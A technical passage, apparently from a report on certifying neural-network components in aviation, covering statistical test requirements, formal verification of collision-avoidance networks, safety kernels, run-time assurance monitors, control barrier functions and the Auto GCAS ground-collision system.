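Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to make this conversion for an aircraft that is taxiing. A camera and a neural network look for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches one. The pilot is also watching, so a missing alert counts only as a minor failure condition. The calculation has five steps:

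1. The hazard assessment permits a malfunction of the alert once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine, divides this allowance among them. Missed signs receive 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes two signs per flight and halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
3. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. Seven misses therefore cause a failure.
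4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of at least seven misses follows the binomial distribution. It reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.
5. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test images. Pai allows an error of 0.012, half the margin, with a probability of one in 1,000 that the test result is further off than that. This takes 26,393 independent images.

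Hoeffding's inequality is practical here because the network's error rate is around one in ten per image. The network can miss that many images because the voting rule turns it into a detector that should miss about one sign in 20,000.

That improvement depends on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot with a 3-second reaction time needs about 66 metres to react and stop. The system must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away, which leaves little more than a second for the 12 images. Glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in most of the others.

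Suppose glare hides the sign throughout one approach in ten, and the network detects it in every image from the other nine. The network misses 10 per cent of images, as the requirement allows, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai argues that the independence assumption is acceptable for setting the requirements but not for verifying them. Testers therefore have to check whole approaches as well as single images. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system's miss rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, they need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, which is feasible in simulation.

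The assumption that misses are unrelated matters even more for severe hazards. The permitted rate for a hazardous failure condition is 10,000 times lower, but the binomial formula would reduce the permitted miss rate only from about 12 per cent of images to about 3 per cent. No certifier should accept so small a change without strong evidence for the assumption. Pai's calculation also assumes a working camera and no similar-looking signs, and it leaves out false alarms.

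### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification can cover every input in a range, not just the inputs that testers try. Much of the research on verifying learned components concerns the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the FAA sponsored as a successor to the system on today's airliners. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), ACAS X uses a large table that gives a penalty for each possible manoeuvre in each situation, and selects the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. The table takes up so much memory that researchers proposed replacing it with neural networks trained to reproduce it.

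For ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, researchers used 45 small neural networks. Each has 300 nodes and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. A node is on if its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once a solver fixes which nodes are on and which are off, the network becomes a set of linear equations. The solver looks for an input that makes the network break a stated rule, excluding combinations of on and off nodes until it finds such an input or no combinations remain. With 300 nodes there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. A solver can exclude most of them in large groups, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

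Reluplex, a solver designed for deep networks, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) used it to prove 177 regions of inputs safe. In 125 of these regions, the network gives the same advice for every input, and in the other 52 it never gives particular wrong answers. The proofs do not cover inputs between the regions.

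A typical rule requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But a network can obey that rule and still cause a collision, because the turn may be too late or the next command may reverse it. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) points out that a guarantee of safety has to account for how the aircraft moves.

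Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the prohibition itself. They started from every arrangement in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the command that led there. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart, the distance at which the encounter begins. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

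Bak and Tran usually found a dangerous encounter in less than a minute, and the original networks, without the rounding, failed in the same encounters. The networks failed even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant responses and another aircraft that flew straight. In one case the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into danger.

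Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the unmanned aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. However, 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. At 964 feet per second, they found another failure. The proof applies only to aircraft that use the same rounding, and they checked for collisions only once a second.

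Random simulation found these failures much less often. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained about 17 failures on average. When the relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. A tester who ran one such batch would probably have seen no collisions in a system that could cause them. But these encounters covered all speeds and directions evenly, so the failure counts do not measure how often collisions would happen in real traffic.

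*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports similar problems in networks that command climbs and descents. It checks the networks using an earlier proof of which manoeuvres are safe. The check found 49,428 regions of inputs where one network gave unsafe advice, such as ordering a descent when the aircraft had already been ordered to climb.

These results concern research prototypes, not the version of ACAS X that authorities approved. They are still a good argument for formally verifying small networks, because verification can find dangerous behaviour that large simulations miss. It also suits prohibitions, since engineers can write "less than 500 feet apart" directly in terms of the network's inputs. The proof is only as reliable as its model of the aircraft, the sensors and the other pilot.

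### Safety nets

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes another way to deal with a network's mistakes, which is to store the correct answers in a small lookup table. Engineers train the network to reproduce the advice in a much larger table, then compare the two at every point in that table. Wherever the network is wrong, they save the correct advice in the smaller table. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no match. The system therefore gives the original table's advice at every point in that table.

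The tests used HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, simplified public systems that Julian and Kochenderfer based on early versions of ACAS X.

| System | Networks | Points checked | Answers the network got right | Size of network and saved entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 40 | About 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 9 | About 36 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The network and its saved corrections would both fit in the memory of a current flight computer, whereas a full ACAS X table needs at least 4 GiB. A less accurate network needs more corrections, but the combined answers stay the same. This makes the approach attractive for certification, because reviewers do not need to know why the network makes mistakes if the system corrects each one.

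The guarantee applies only at the points in the table. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest point. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced around the circle, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or almost 4,000 feet sideways at a distance of 50,000 feet. An earlier design included a proof that the network agreed with the table throughout the regions between points, though only for fixed speeds.

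A safety net also cannot correct an error in the original table. If the table recommends a turn that leads to a collision, the system will recommend the same turn. A separate analysis has to show that the table complies with the prohibition.

Safety nets suit a network that compresses a known function with a few inputs. For such a function, a table already specifies the right answer at every point, so checking the network against it verifies a positive requirement. Most learned components exist because nobody could write such a table. The number of points also grows quickly as the system becomes more realistic. HorizontalCAS, which fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, has 53,792 points for each network, while covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion.

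### Searching for likely failures

Engineers can simulate systems that are too complicated to check exhaustively, but failures may be so rare that random simulations seldom contain one. Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then corrects the result. If a simulator produces an encounter 1,000 times as often as it happens in service, each collision in that encounter counts as one thousandth of a collision. This can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed, but the estimate can be unreliable if engineers choose the wrong encounters to favour.

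*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses a learning algorithm to find failures. At each step of a simulation, the algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or a turn by another aircraft. It gains points if the disturbances lead to a failure and loses points for choosing unlikely disturbances. The penalties are based on the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is the most likely one the search found.

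The probabilities matter because a search that ignored them could nearly always produce a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No self-driving car could avoid that crash, so it reveals little about the software.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They counted an encounter as a failure if two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulator was too complicated for the algorithm to control every detail, so the algorithm chose the starting values for the random number generators instead. Lee and colleagues reported the failures they found to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside the older system to look for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. This comparison can help an authority check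 whether a replacement introduces new dangers.

Adaptive stress testing needs no access to the component's internal workings and can use a detailed simulator. However, Lee and colleagues state that such searches generally cannot prove that no failures exist. If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe, the algorithm may have stopped too early, or the simulator may be unable to reproduce the dangerous situation.

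The estimate of what is likely also depends on the model of other traffic. For ACAS X, researchers built such models from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. A new kind of air taxi has no comparable record, so engineers have to rely partly on expert judgement. Random simulation and importance sampling have the same limitation, because they also use the model to represent conditions in service.

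### When the input is an image

A collision-avoidance network receives distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can use those quantities to define what it must not do. This is harder for a network that receives camera images. Even a 200-by-200-pixel colour image contains 120,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula that identifies the images in which an aircraft is about to leave the runway. Engineers can define the prohibited outcome using the aircraft's position, but then they need to know which images the camera could produce at each position, in every kind of light and weather.

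*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that developers often fall back on testing a network with images held out of its training. It proposes monitoring the features that a runway-detecting network computes internally, but acknowledges that fully explaining a deep network's decisions is still not possible.

Formal verification can establish narrower facts, for example that the network's answer to an image stays the same if the camera moves slightly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) checks networks against camera movements in three dimensions and reports weaknesses that earlier work had missed. A network that passes these checks can still be wrong, because a stable answer is not necessarily correct. A proof about variations of one runway photograph does not cover a photograph of a different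 runway in the rain.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) comes closer to checking for the prohibited outcome by replacing the camera with a second network. This network generates an image from the vehicle's position and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. A verifier can then calculate which images are possible, which commands they could lead to, and where the vehicle could go next.

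Akinwande and colleagues tested the full method on an emergency braking system. A group of states counts as resolved if the procedure either proves it safe or finds a failure in it. For a greyscale version, an earlier verifier had left 38 per cent of the possible states unresolved, and the new procedure resolved all of them. For a colour version that nobody had verified before, it resolved more than 80 per cent. For a taxiing aircraft, they tested how well the second network reproduced the images but did not run the safety verification.

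This is substantial progress, and it gives engineers a way to connect camera images to a rule that prohibits a movement. But Akinwande and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the generated images are faithful. They trained the second network on images from a simulator, so a certifier would also need evidence that the simulator matches a real camera. If the simulator never shows glare on a wet runway, a proof based on it does not cover that condition.

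*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) avoids the second network by running a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and a simple controller steers it. The paper's software uses the results so far to choose new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. One run takes about 3 minutes, so 3 billion runs would take a single simulator about 17,000 years. The guided search needs far fewer runs, but the 3/n bound does not apply because the search does not choose them at random.

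He and Schumann compared two networks, one slightly biased on one side of the centreline and the other with large errors far out on the opposite side. Both kept the aircraft on course well enough because the controller tolerated their errors. This supports judging the aircraft by its path as well as checking the network's accuracy. They also found that one set of training images covered ordinary runs down the runway but not runs in which the aircraft entered halfway along.

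He and Schumann conclude that engineers cannot completely verify many of a complex system's safety requirements at design time. They therefore add run-time assurance, with a monitor that can switch to the other network or to a trusted fallback while the aircraft is moving.

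## Enforcing a prohibition in flight

Checks before flight seldom rule out every dangerous command that a learned component could give. Designers can limit the harm by adding a small, trusted part that blocks or replaces such commands as they occur. The safety case then depends largely on showing that this part works.

### Safety kernels

A computer that holds secret files runs far more software than anyone can check. Designers of secure systems therefore put the protection in a security kernel, a small program that handles every request to read or write a file. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, the Anderson Panel set three conditions for such a mechanism. It must enforce the policy correctly and be small enough to analyse completely, nothing may bypass it, and no other software may alter it.

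Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could protect properties other than secrecy. He concluded that it can rigorously exclude certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restates Rushby's condition for a kernel that maintains a safety rule P:

∀σ ∈ op*: P(σ).

Here op stands for the operations the system can perform, inside or outside the kernel, and σ is any sequence of them. The condition means that P holds after every sequence. It does not depend on the other software working, because even random commands would only produce another sequence. For the condition to hold, the kernel must control all the variables in P, and nothing outside it may be able to make P false.

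Ammann applied the idea to traffic lights, whose control programs could exceed 10 megabytes of source code. The kernel stores the colour of each light and the time it last changed. Other software can change a light only by calling the kernel, which enforces four rules:

- At least one light in every pair of conflicting directions is red.
- A light does not leave red until the conflicting lights have been red for a set clearance time.
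- A light does not leave yellow until a set time has passed.
- After an error, the lights flash for a minimum period before normal operation resumes.

In an earlier analysis, Leveson, Cha and Shimeall had found a fault in a sample controller that could turn a light from green straight to red. The program could still request this change with Ammann's kernel in place, but the kernel would reject it and could log the fault. Ammann left the minimum green time out of the kernel because cutting a green light short is not a safety failure, and the controller sometimes has to do it to let an emergency vehicle through.

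The kernel controls the colours recorded in software, but not the lamps. A short circuit can light two conflicting greens even when the software's commands are safe. Traffic lights therefore have a separate hardware unit that checks the signals and can force the lights to flash. That unit applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds at every junction, so it would allow a 5-second delay at a junction that needs 6. The kernel can store the right delay for each junction, and Ammann recommends using both the kernel and the hardware unit.

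Rushby's first demand is harder to meet for an aircraft, because the wind can move the aircraft and software can't control the wind. A proof that a drone will stay inside a field therefore has to assume limits on the wind and on how the drone responds to commands.

Faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should, are harder to exclude. In his later survey, Rushby explains that a kernel influences other software mainly through the facilities it does not provide. If only the kernel can change the lights, and it has no operation that turns conflicting lights green, no other program can do so. But withholding operations cannot make a program act. A controller that never requests a green light leaves everyone waiting at red without breaking any of the four rules. To prevent this, the kernel would have to schedule the traffic itself, which would make it larger and harder to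 check.

A kernel can use a clock to detect that an action is overdue, but a trustworthy function then has to perform the action. Aircraft need such a function even for faults of commission. When Ammann's kernel rejects a request, the lights stay as they were, which is usually safe. But a drone flying towards a fence at 20 metres per second will cross it if the kernel only discards the next command.

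### From factory upgrades to run-time assurance

One solution came from factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant where researchers had improved the yield of a process. The line manager refused to install the new software because the last attempt to modify the control program had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars.

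The standard protection against failures was to run the same software on several computers and use the majority's output. This does not help with upgrades. If a minority of the computers run the new version, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If a majority run it and it contains a bug, the system fails.

Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which allows controllers to give different outputs as long as each meets the same safety specification. They divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. According to Crenshaw (2008), a 2001 paper by Sha describes switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system gains the first controller's features without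 losing the second's safety.

Run-time assurance applies this arrangement to aircraft. ASTM's standard F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), names the parts. The table shows what each part might do in a drone that must not leave a field.

| Part | General role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task without conventional assurance | A neural network steers the drone over the crops |
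| Input manager | Checks data and supplies trusted data to the other parts | Compares position readings with the measured speed |
| Safety monitor | Judges whether the aircraft is about to break a prohibition | Compares the distance to the fence with the distance needed to stop |
| Switch | Selects which function controls the aircraft | Replaces the network's commands with braking commands |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Stops the drone, then lands it if necessary |

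Every part except the complex function needs assurance. The complex function could be a neural network or an off-the-shelf autopilot with no development records. The standard also allows a human to act as the complex function or the recovery function.

Suppose the network mistakes a shadow for a row of crops and steers the drone towards the fence at 20 metres per second. Given the figures in the earlier containment example, the drone must start to react 80 metres from the fence.

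1. The input manager checks the drone's position and speed and passes them to the monitor.
2. The monitor calculates the stopping distance and compares it with the distance to the fence.
3. At 80 metres, the monitor tells the switch to disconnect the network.
4. The recovery function brakes until the drone stops.
5. The drone lands, or the network regains control once it is safe to continue.

The last step, returning control to the network, needs its own rule. If the network regains control as soon as the drone stops, it may steer toward the fence again, and the drone could alternate between advancing and braking until its battery runs low. Designers can require a minimum distance from the fence before the network resumes control, or limit the number of interventions in one flight. The 2017 edition of F3269 treated repeated recoveries during a mission as a possible sign that the complex function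 was not working properly.

The 2021 edition of the standard defines the system's coverage as the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. A monitor that can detect the fence in a gale adds no coverage if the drone cannot brake in that gale. The standard also defines bounds that keep the aircraft in a safe state, and counts any violation of them as a failure of the run-time assurance system. So if the drone crosses the fence, that system has failed, even if the network gave the command.

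Simplex traditionally requires a proof before flight that the backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace this proof. For instance, the system could accept a command only after finding a complete plan for reaching a safe stop from the resulting state. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the last one that passed. This lets designers use powerful backup controllers they cannot verify in advance, but they must then trust the program that checks the plans.

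### Correcting commands

Switching replaces all the network's commands, even if a small change would be enough. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the aircraft's state x, such as its position and speed, and define the safe set as the states in which h(x) is at least 0. They then allow only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches 0. At h = 0 the aircraft may only hold h steady or increase it, so an aircraft that starts in the safe set stays there.

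As in the containment example, it is not enough for the drone to be inside the fence, because it may already be too close to stop. The function h therefore subtracts the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the fence, v is the speed towards it and a is the braking rate. (This leaves out the reaction time and position error to keep the example short.) If u is the acceleration towards the fence and α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

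u ≤ a(kh/v − 1).

The table gives the limits for a drone flying at 20 metres per second, with a braking rate of 4 m/s² and k set to 1 per second.

| Distance to fence | h | Highest permitted acceleration towards the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 30 m | 2 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 60 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² (slow down gently) |
| 50 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

At each step, a program finds the permitted command closest to the one the network gave. If the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 80 metres, the program leaves the command unchanged. If the network gives the same command at 60 metres, the program slows the drone at 2 m/s² instead. A switching system with the same assumptions could leave the network in control until 50 metres and would then have to brake as hard as possible.

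Small corrections disturb the mission less, which matters for a drone that works near a fence all day or an air taxi with passengers. They also start earlier, so there are more of them. Raising k delays the corrections and makes them sharper. With k at 2, the drone can hold its speed until 60 metres.

Switching has advantages too. Engineers can test a recovery manoeuvre as a complete flight path, whereas a barrier function has to leave at least one permitted command in every state the aircraft can reach, which is hard to arrange for an aeroplane because it cannot stop in mid-air. A barrier function also provides no way to end the flight, so if the network keeps commanding the drone towards the fence, the corrections will hold it near the fence while its battery drains. Designers can combine the two methods by correcting occasional bad commands and switching to a landing if they persist.

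### Multiplying small probabilities

The case for run-time assurance rests partly on a multiplication. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network gives one hazardous command per 1,000 flight hours and the protection misses one in 10,000 of them. The rate of uncorrected hazardous commands is then

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour equals the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure condition but is 100 times too high for a catastrophic one. Testing the two parts separately is also far easier than testing the whole. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, testers need about 3,000 hours to support a rate of 10⁻³ per hour for the first part. To support a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hazardous command for the second, they need about 30,000 such commands, which they can create in simulation. Demonstrating 10⁻⁷ per hour directly would take about 30 million hours.

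The multiplication is valid only if the protection is no more likely to fail when the network gives a hazardous command than at other times. Suppose both use the same position sensor. When it fails, the network steers the wrong way and the monitor cannot detect the mistake. If such failures occur at a rate c, the total becomes approximately

10⁻³ × p + c,

where p is the fraction of other hazardous commands that the protection misses.

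| Hazardous commands missed (p) | Shared sensor failures per hour (c) | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

A shared sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours makes the total risk about 100 times higher. Even if only one in ten of its failures led to a hazardous command, it would contribute ten times as much risk as everything else. Adding a second sensor of a different kind could therefore remove most of the risk, while making the rest of the protection ten times better would reduce it only slightly.

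The network and its monitor can fail at the same time even if they share no parts. Suppose a tenth of the network's hazardous commands occur when the sun is low, and glare then makes the monitor, which has its own camera, miss one in 100 of those commands. The overall miss rate rises to about one in 900, and the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Testers who ran the monitor mainly at midday would not notice the increase.

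Rushby describes the same difficulty with programs that separate teams write for the same task. In experiments, the programs sometimes failed together, and theoretical work showed that even independent mistakes can produce correlated failures. Engineers would have to measure how often both programs fail at once, but in a highly critical system joint failures should be too rare to measure. A claim of independence therefore depends heavily on the design, including separate sensors, power supplies and computers.

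In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain how designers can divide development assurance between a function and its monitor or backup. In a conventional design, a simple monitor might meet Level A while the complex function it checks meets the less demanding Level C. In another established pattern, the main function meets Level A and an independent backup meets Level C. They suggest that designers could reverse this second pattern when the main function is a learned component, so that the backup meets Level A and the learned component meets Level C. They think a learned component with no monitor or backup is unlikely to be acceptable for functions with moderate or higher safety requirements.

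They also warn that checking only whether an output is within range may not be enough, since an ordinary command can be dangerous in some surroundings. A monitor that takes the surroundings into account needs more information, which makes it harder to verify.

### How the protection can fail

If sensors give a monitor the wrong position for a drone, it may not intervene when the drone crosses the fence. F3269-21 therefore includes a check called dynamic consistency, which uses known models of behaviour to compare measurements from independent sources. A position reading that jumps by 50 metres in a tenth of a second is clearly wrong, because the drone would have to be flying at 500 metres per second. A slow drift is harder to detect, because an error that grows by half a metre per second looks like ordinary movement, yet it uses up the 10-metre allowance for position error in 20 seconds.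 An independent measurement of speed could reveal the drift if it were accurate enough.

An aircraft gets closer to a limit during every delay between the sensor and the recovery. The 2017 edition of F3269 distinguished hard limits, which the aircraft must not exceed, from the thresholds that trigger a recovery. It required manufacturers to set the thresholds far enough inside the limits to cover delays in the inputs, the decision and the recovery.

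*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary NASA recommendations, calls for evidence that the recovery function is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might call on it. Stopping is a good recovery for a multirotor over an empty field, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. In a narrowing valley, it may pass the last point at which it can turn or climb out while it is still far from the terrain. Its monitor has to intervene by that point, so it cannot rely on distance to the terrain alone.

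Damage can also make a good recovery function ineffective. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system responds, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. Suppose a failed motor halves the drone's braking rate to 2 m/s². The drone now needs 130 metres to react and stop, including the allowance for position error. A monitor that still intervenes at 80 metres could let it stop 50 metres outside the field. A recovery may also break another prohibition, for example by turning the drone away from the fence and towards another aircraft.

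**Unneeded interventions.** A monitor that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the monitor will intervene unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. The network in the earlier example gives a hazardous command once in 1,000 hours, so there would be about 36 false alarms for every hazardous command.

Brat and Pai say that a higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable where more is at stake, which is reasonable if the recovery is harmless. But if the recovery is an emergency landing with a one in 100,000 chance of hurting someone, the false alarms would cause about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, more than three times the rate of uncorrected hazardous commands. Requiring three bad checks in a row would remove many of the false alarms, but it would delay a real intervention by 0.2 seconds, during which the drone travels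 4 metres.

### Monitoring a camera during landing

Unlike a drone near a surveyed fence, an aircraft that lands by camera may have no simple measurement to compare with its network's output. Having the network estimate its own uncertainty, and rejecting its output when the estimate is high, may not catch a serious error. The uncertainty estimate can be low even when the network is badly wrong about an image unlike those in its training.

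Valentin, Katz and colleagues combine predicted uncertainty with a check based on the runway's known shape in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025). They adapted the check from a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty signal among several.

1. The network locates the four corners of the runway in an image and gives a standard deviation σ for each coordinate.
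2. A program calculates the position and orientation of the aircraft that best fit the eight coordinates, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. From that position, it calculates where the corners ought to appear.
4. It divides each difference r between the two sets of coordinates by σ, then adds up the squares. If the sum is too large, it rejects the network's output.

The sum is roughly S = Σ(r/σ)², with a correction for how the image changes as the aircraft moves. Position and orientation are six unknowns, so eight coordinates leave two for checking. If the network's errors match its stated uncertainties, S should exceed 13.8 in one image in 1,000. If the images were independent, that would cause a false alarm about every 33 seconds at 30 images a second, so a practical system would need to combine results from several images.

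The check depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. If every σ were half its correct value, S would be four times too large and the false alarm rate would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 18 per cent, whereas doubling every σ would reduce S to a quarter of its correct value and the check would miss more errors. Valentin and colleagues found that their network was slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its standard deviations by about 20 per cent for use in a safety-critical system.

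They tested the method on 1,261 runway images from a public dataset. To imitate a mistake they had seen the network make, they shifted the predicted far end of the runway by 184 metres. S clearly separated the altered predictions from the normal ones.

This is good evidence that the check can catch a large error of that kind. The test did not include flights, and smaller errors would be harder to detect. Valentin and colleagues also note that the check gets worse as the errors in the corners become more correlated. If a camera slips in its mount, all four corners may move together in the image. The runway then keeps its shape, so a slightly different aircraft orientation fits the wrong coordinates almost perfectly. An independent measurement of orientation could reveal the fault.

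To be safe, an aircraft that rejects a bad measurement also needs a recovery function, such as one that abandons the approach and climbs away using other instruments.

### Assuring the monitor

Run-time assurance helps certification only if the trusted parts are easier to assure than the function they protect against. Brat and Pai recommend that these parts be simpler than the system they observe and as independent of it as possible. The monitor needs a level of assurance that matches the severity of the worst outcome it is meant to prevent and is at least as high as the observed system's. Its designers must also analyse how the monitor could cause a hazard.

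Brat and Pai want engineers to trace each of the monitor's requirements to its code and back again. Such tracing is impractical for a neural network but feasible for a monitor, because people write the monitor's rules. The rules should come from system requirements and safety analyses that experts in the field have validated. Engineers should also check that the conditions they assumed for the monitor match those in which the aircraft will fly, and keep the monitor's data for analysis after a flight.

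Brat and Pai's recommendations mostly agree with F3269-21 but differ on what assurance the untrusted function needs. The standard supports the use of functions that have not been through conventional development assurance. Brat and Pai state that adding run-time assurance does not remove the obligation to assure the original function, because assuring that function gives a second layer of defence against unforeseen interactions. They consider their position consistent with the standard's warning against using run-time assurance to make up for poor design.

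This disagreement matters because designers turn to run-time assurance when they cannot meet the usual requirements for a learned component. If those requirements still applied in full, the monitor would make the aircraft safer without making it much easier to certify. Fenn and colleagues describe a more workable compromise, a split between assurance levels. The network would still have to meet less demanding requirements, which would reduce the number of hazardous commands, and the calculation of 10⁻⁷ per hour depends on that number as much as on the monitor.

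Even a well-designed monitor can contain programming errors. Engineers at NASA use a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. They describe the conditions to watch for, and a compiler turns the description into a C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool built to prove that each compiled program matches its description.

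The proof is a bisimulation, which shows that two programs stay in corresponding states at every step. One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. The Copilot description treats the readings as an endless series, while the C program stores only five and overwrites the oldest. CopilotVerifier proves that the stored values always correspond to the right part of the series, so for any readings, both versions give the same signals at the same steps. The tool also proves either that the C program cannot crash or that it crashes only when the Copilot description would.

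Scott and colleagues completed the project in just under a year by building on existing verification tools. While testing it, they found several errors in the Copilot compiler, including unsafe use of memory. Another error affected a function that gives the sign of a number, which returned 0 for an input of zero in the description but 1 in the C program. A monitor that used this function to tell whether a drone was approaching a fence or moving away could have misclassified a hovering drone. The Copilot developers have fixed these errors.

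CopilotVerifier checks the translation, but not whether the engineers described the right condition. If they forget the tailwind in the containment example and write 80 metres where the drone needs 113, the tool can still prove that the compiled monitor will intervene at 80 metres.

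## What flight trials have shown

A proof that a monitor will intervene in time depends on a model of how the aircraft moves. Flight trials check that model against real sensors, delays and air. The longest trials tested a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. More recent trials have tested systems that enforce airspace boundaries, altitude limits and minimum distances from obstacles, sometimes several at once.

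### Auto GCAS

Disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, which engineers call controlled flight into terrain. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such accidents to US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), these accidents cause about a quarter of aircraft losses but three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

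Older systems only warn the pilot, which does not help one who has blacked out. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a joint project of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA, briefly takes control and pulls the aircraft up. It enforces a simple prohibition, but its designers ranked that prohibition last of three rules. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of NASA slides, gives the order:

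1. Do no harm. The system manoeuvres only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to open-source versions of the system, explains the ranking. If the software cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, a "recovery" could pull it into the ground, so the system switches itself off. The second rule accounts for pilots turning off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them without its protection.

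Both rules assume that a competent pilot is usually in control. If the protection on an autonomous aircraft switches itself off, the function it was meant to check stays in control. Designers of uncrewed aircraft therefore need another fallback for when sensor readings are in doubt.

Auto GCAS needs no extra sensors. It predicts a collision from the aircraft's own motion and a stored map of ground heights:

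1. The software scans the map around the aircraft's projected path, sorts the points by distance and keeps the highest in each distance band. This gives a side view of the terrain ahead.
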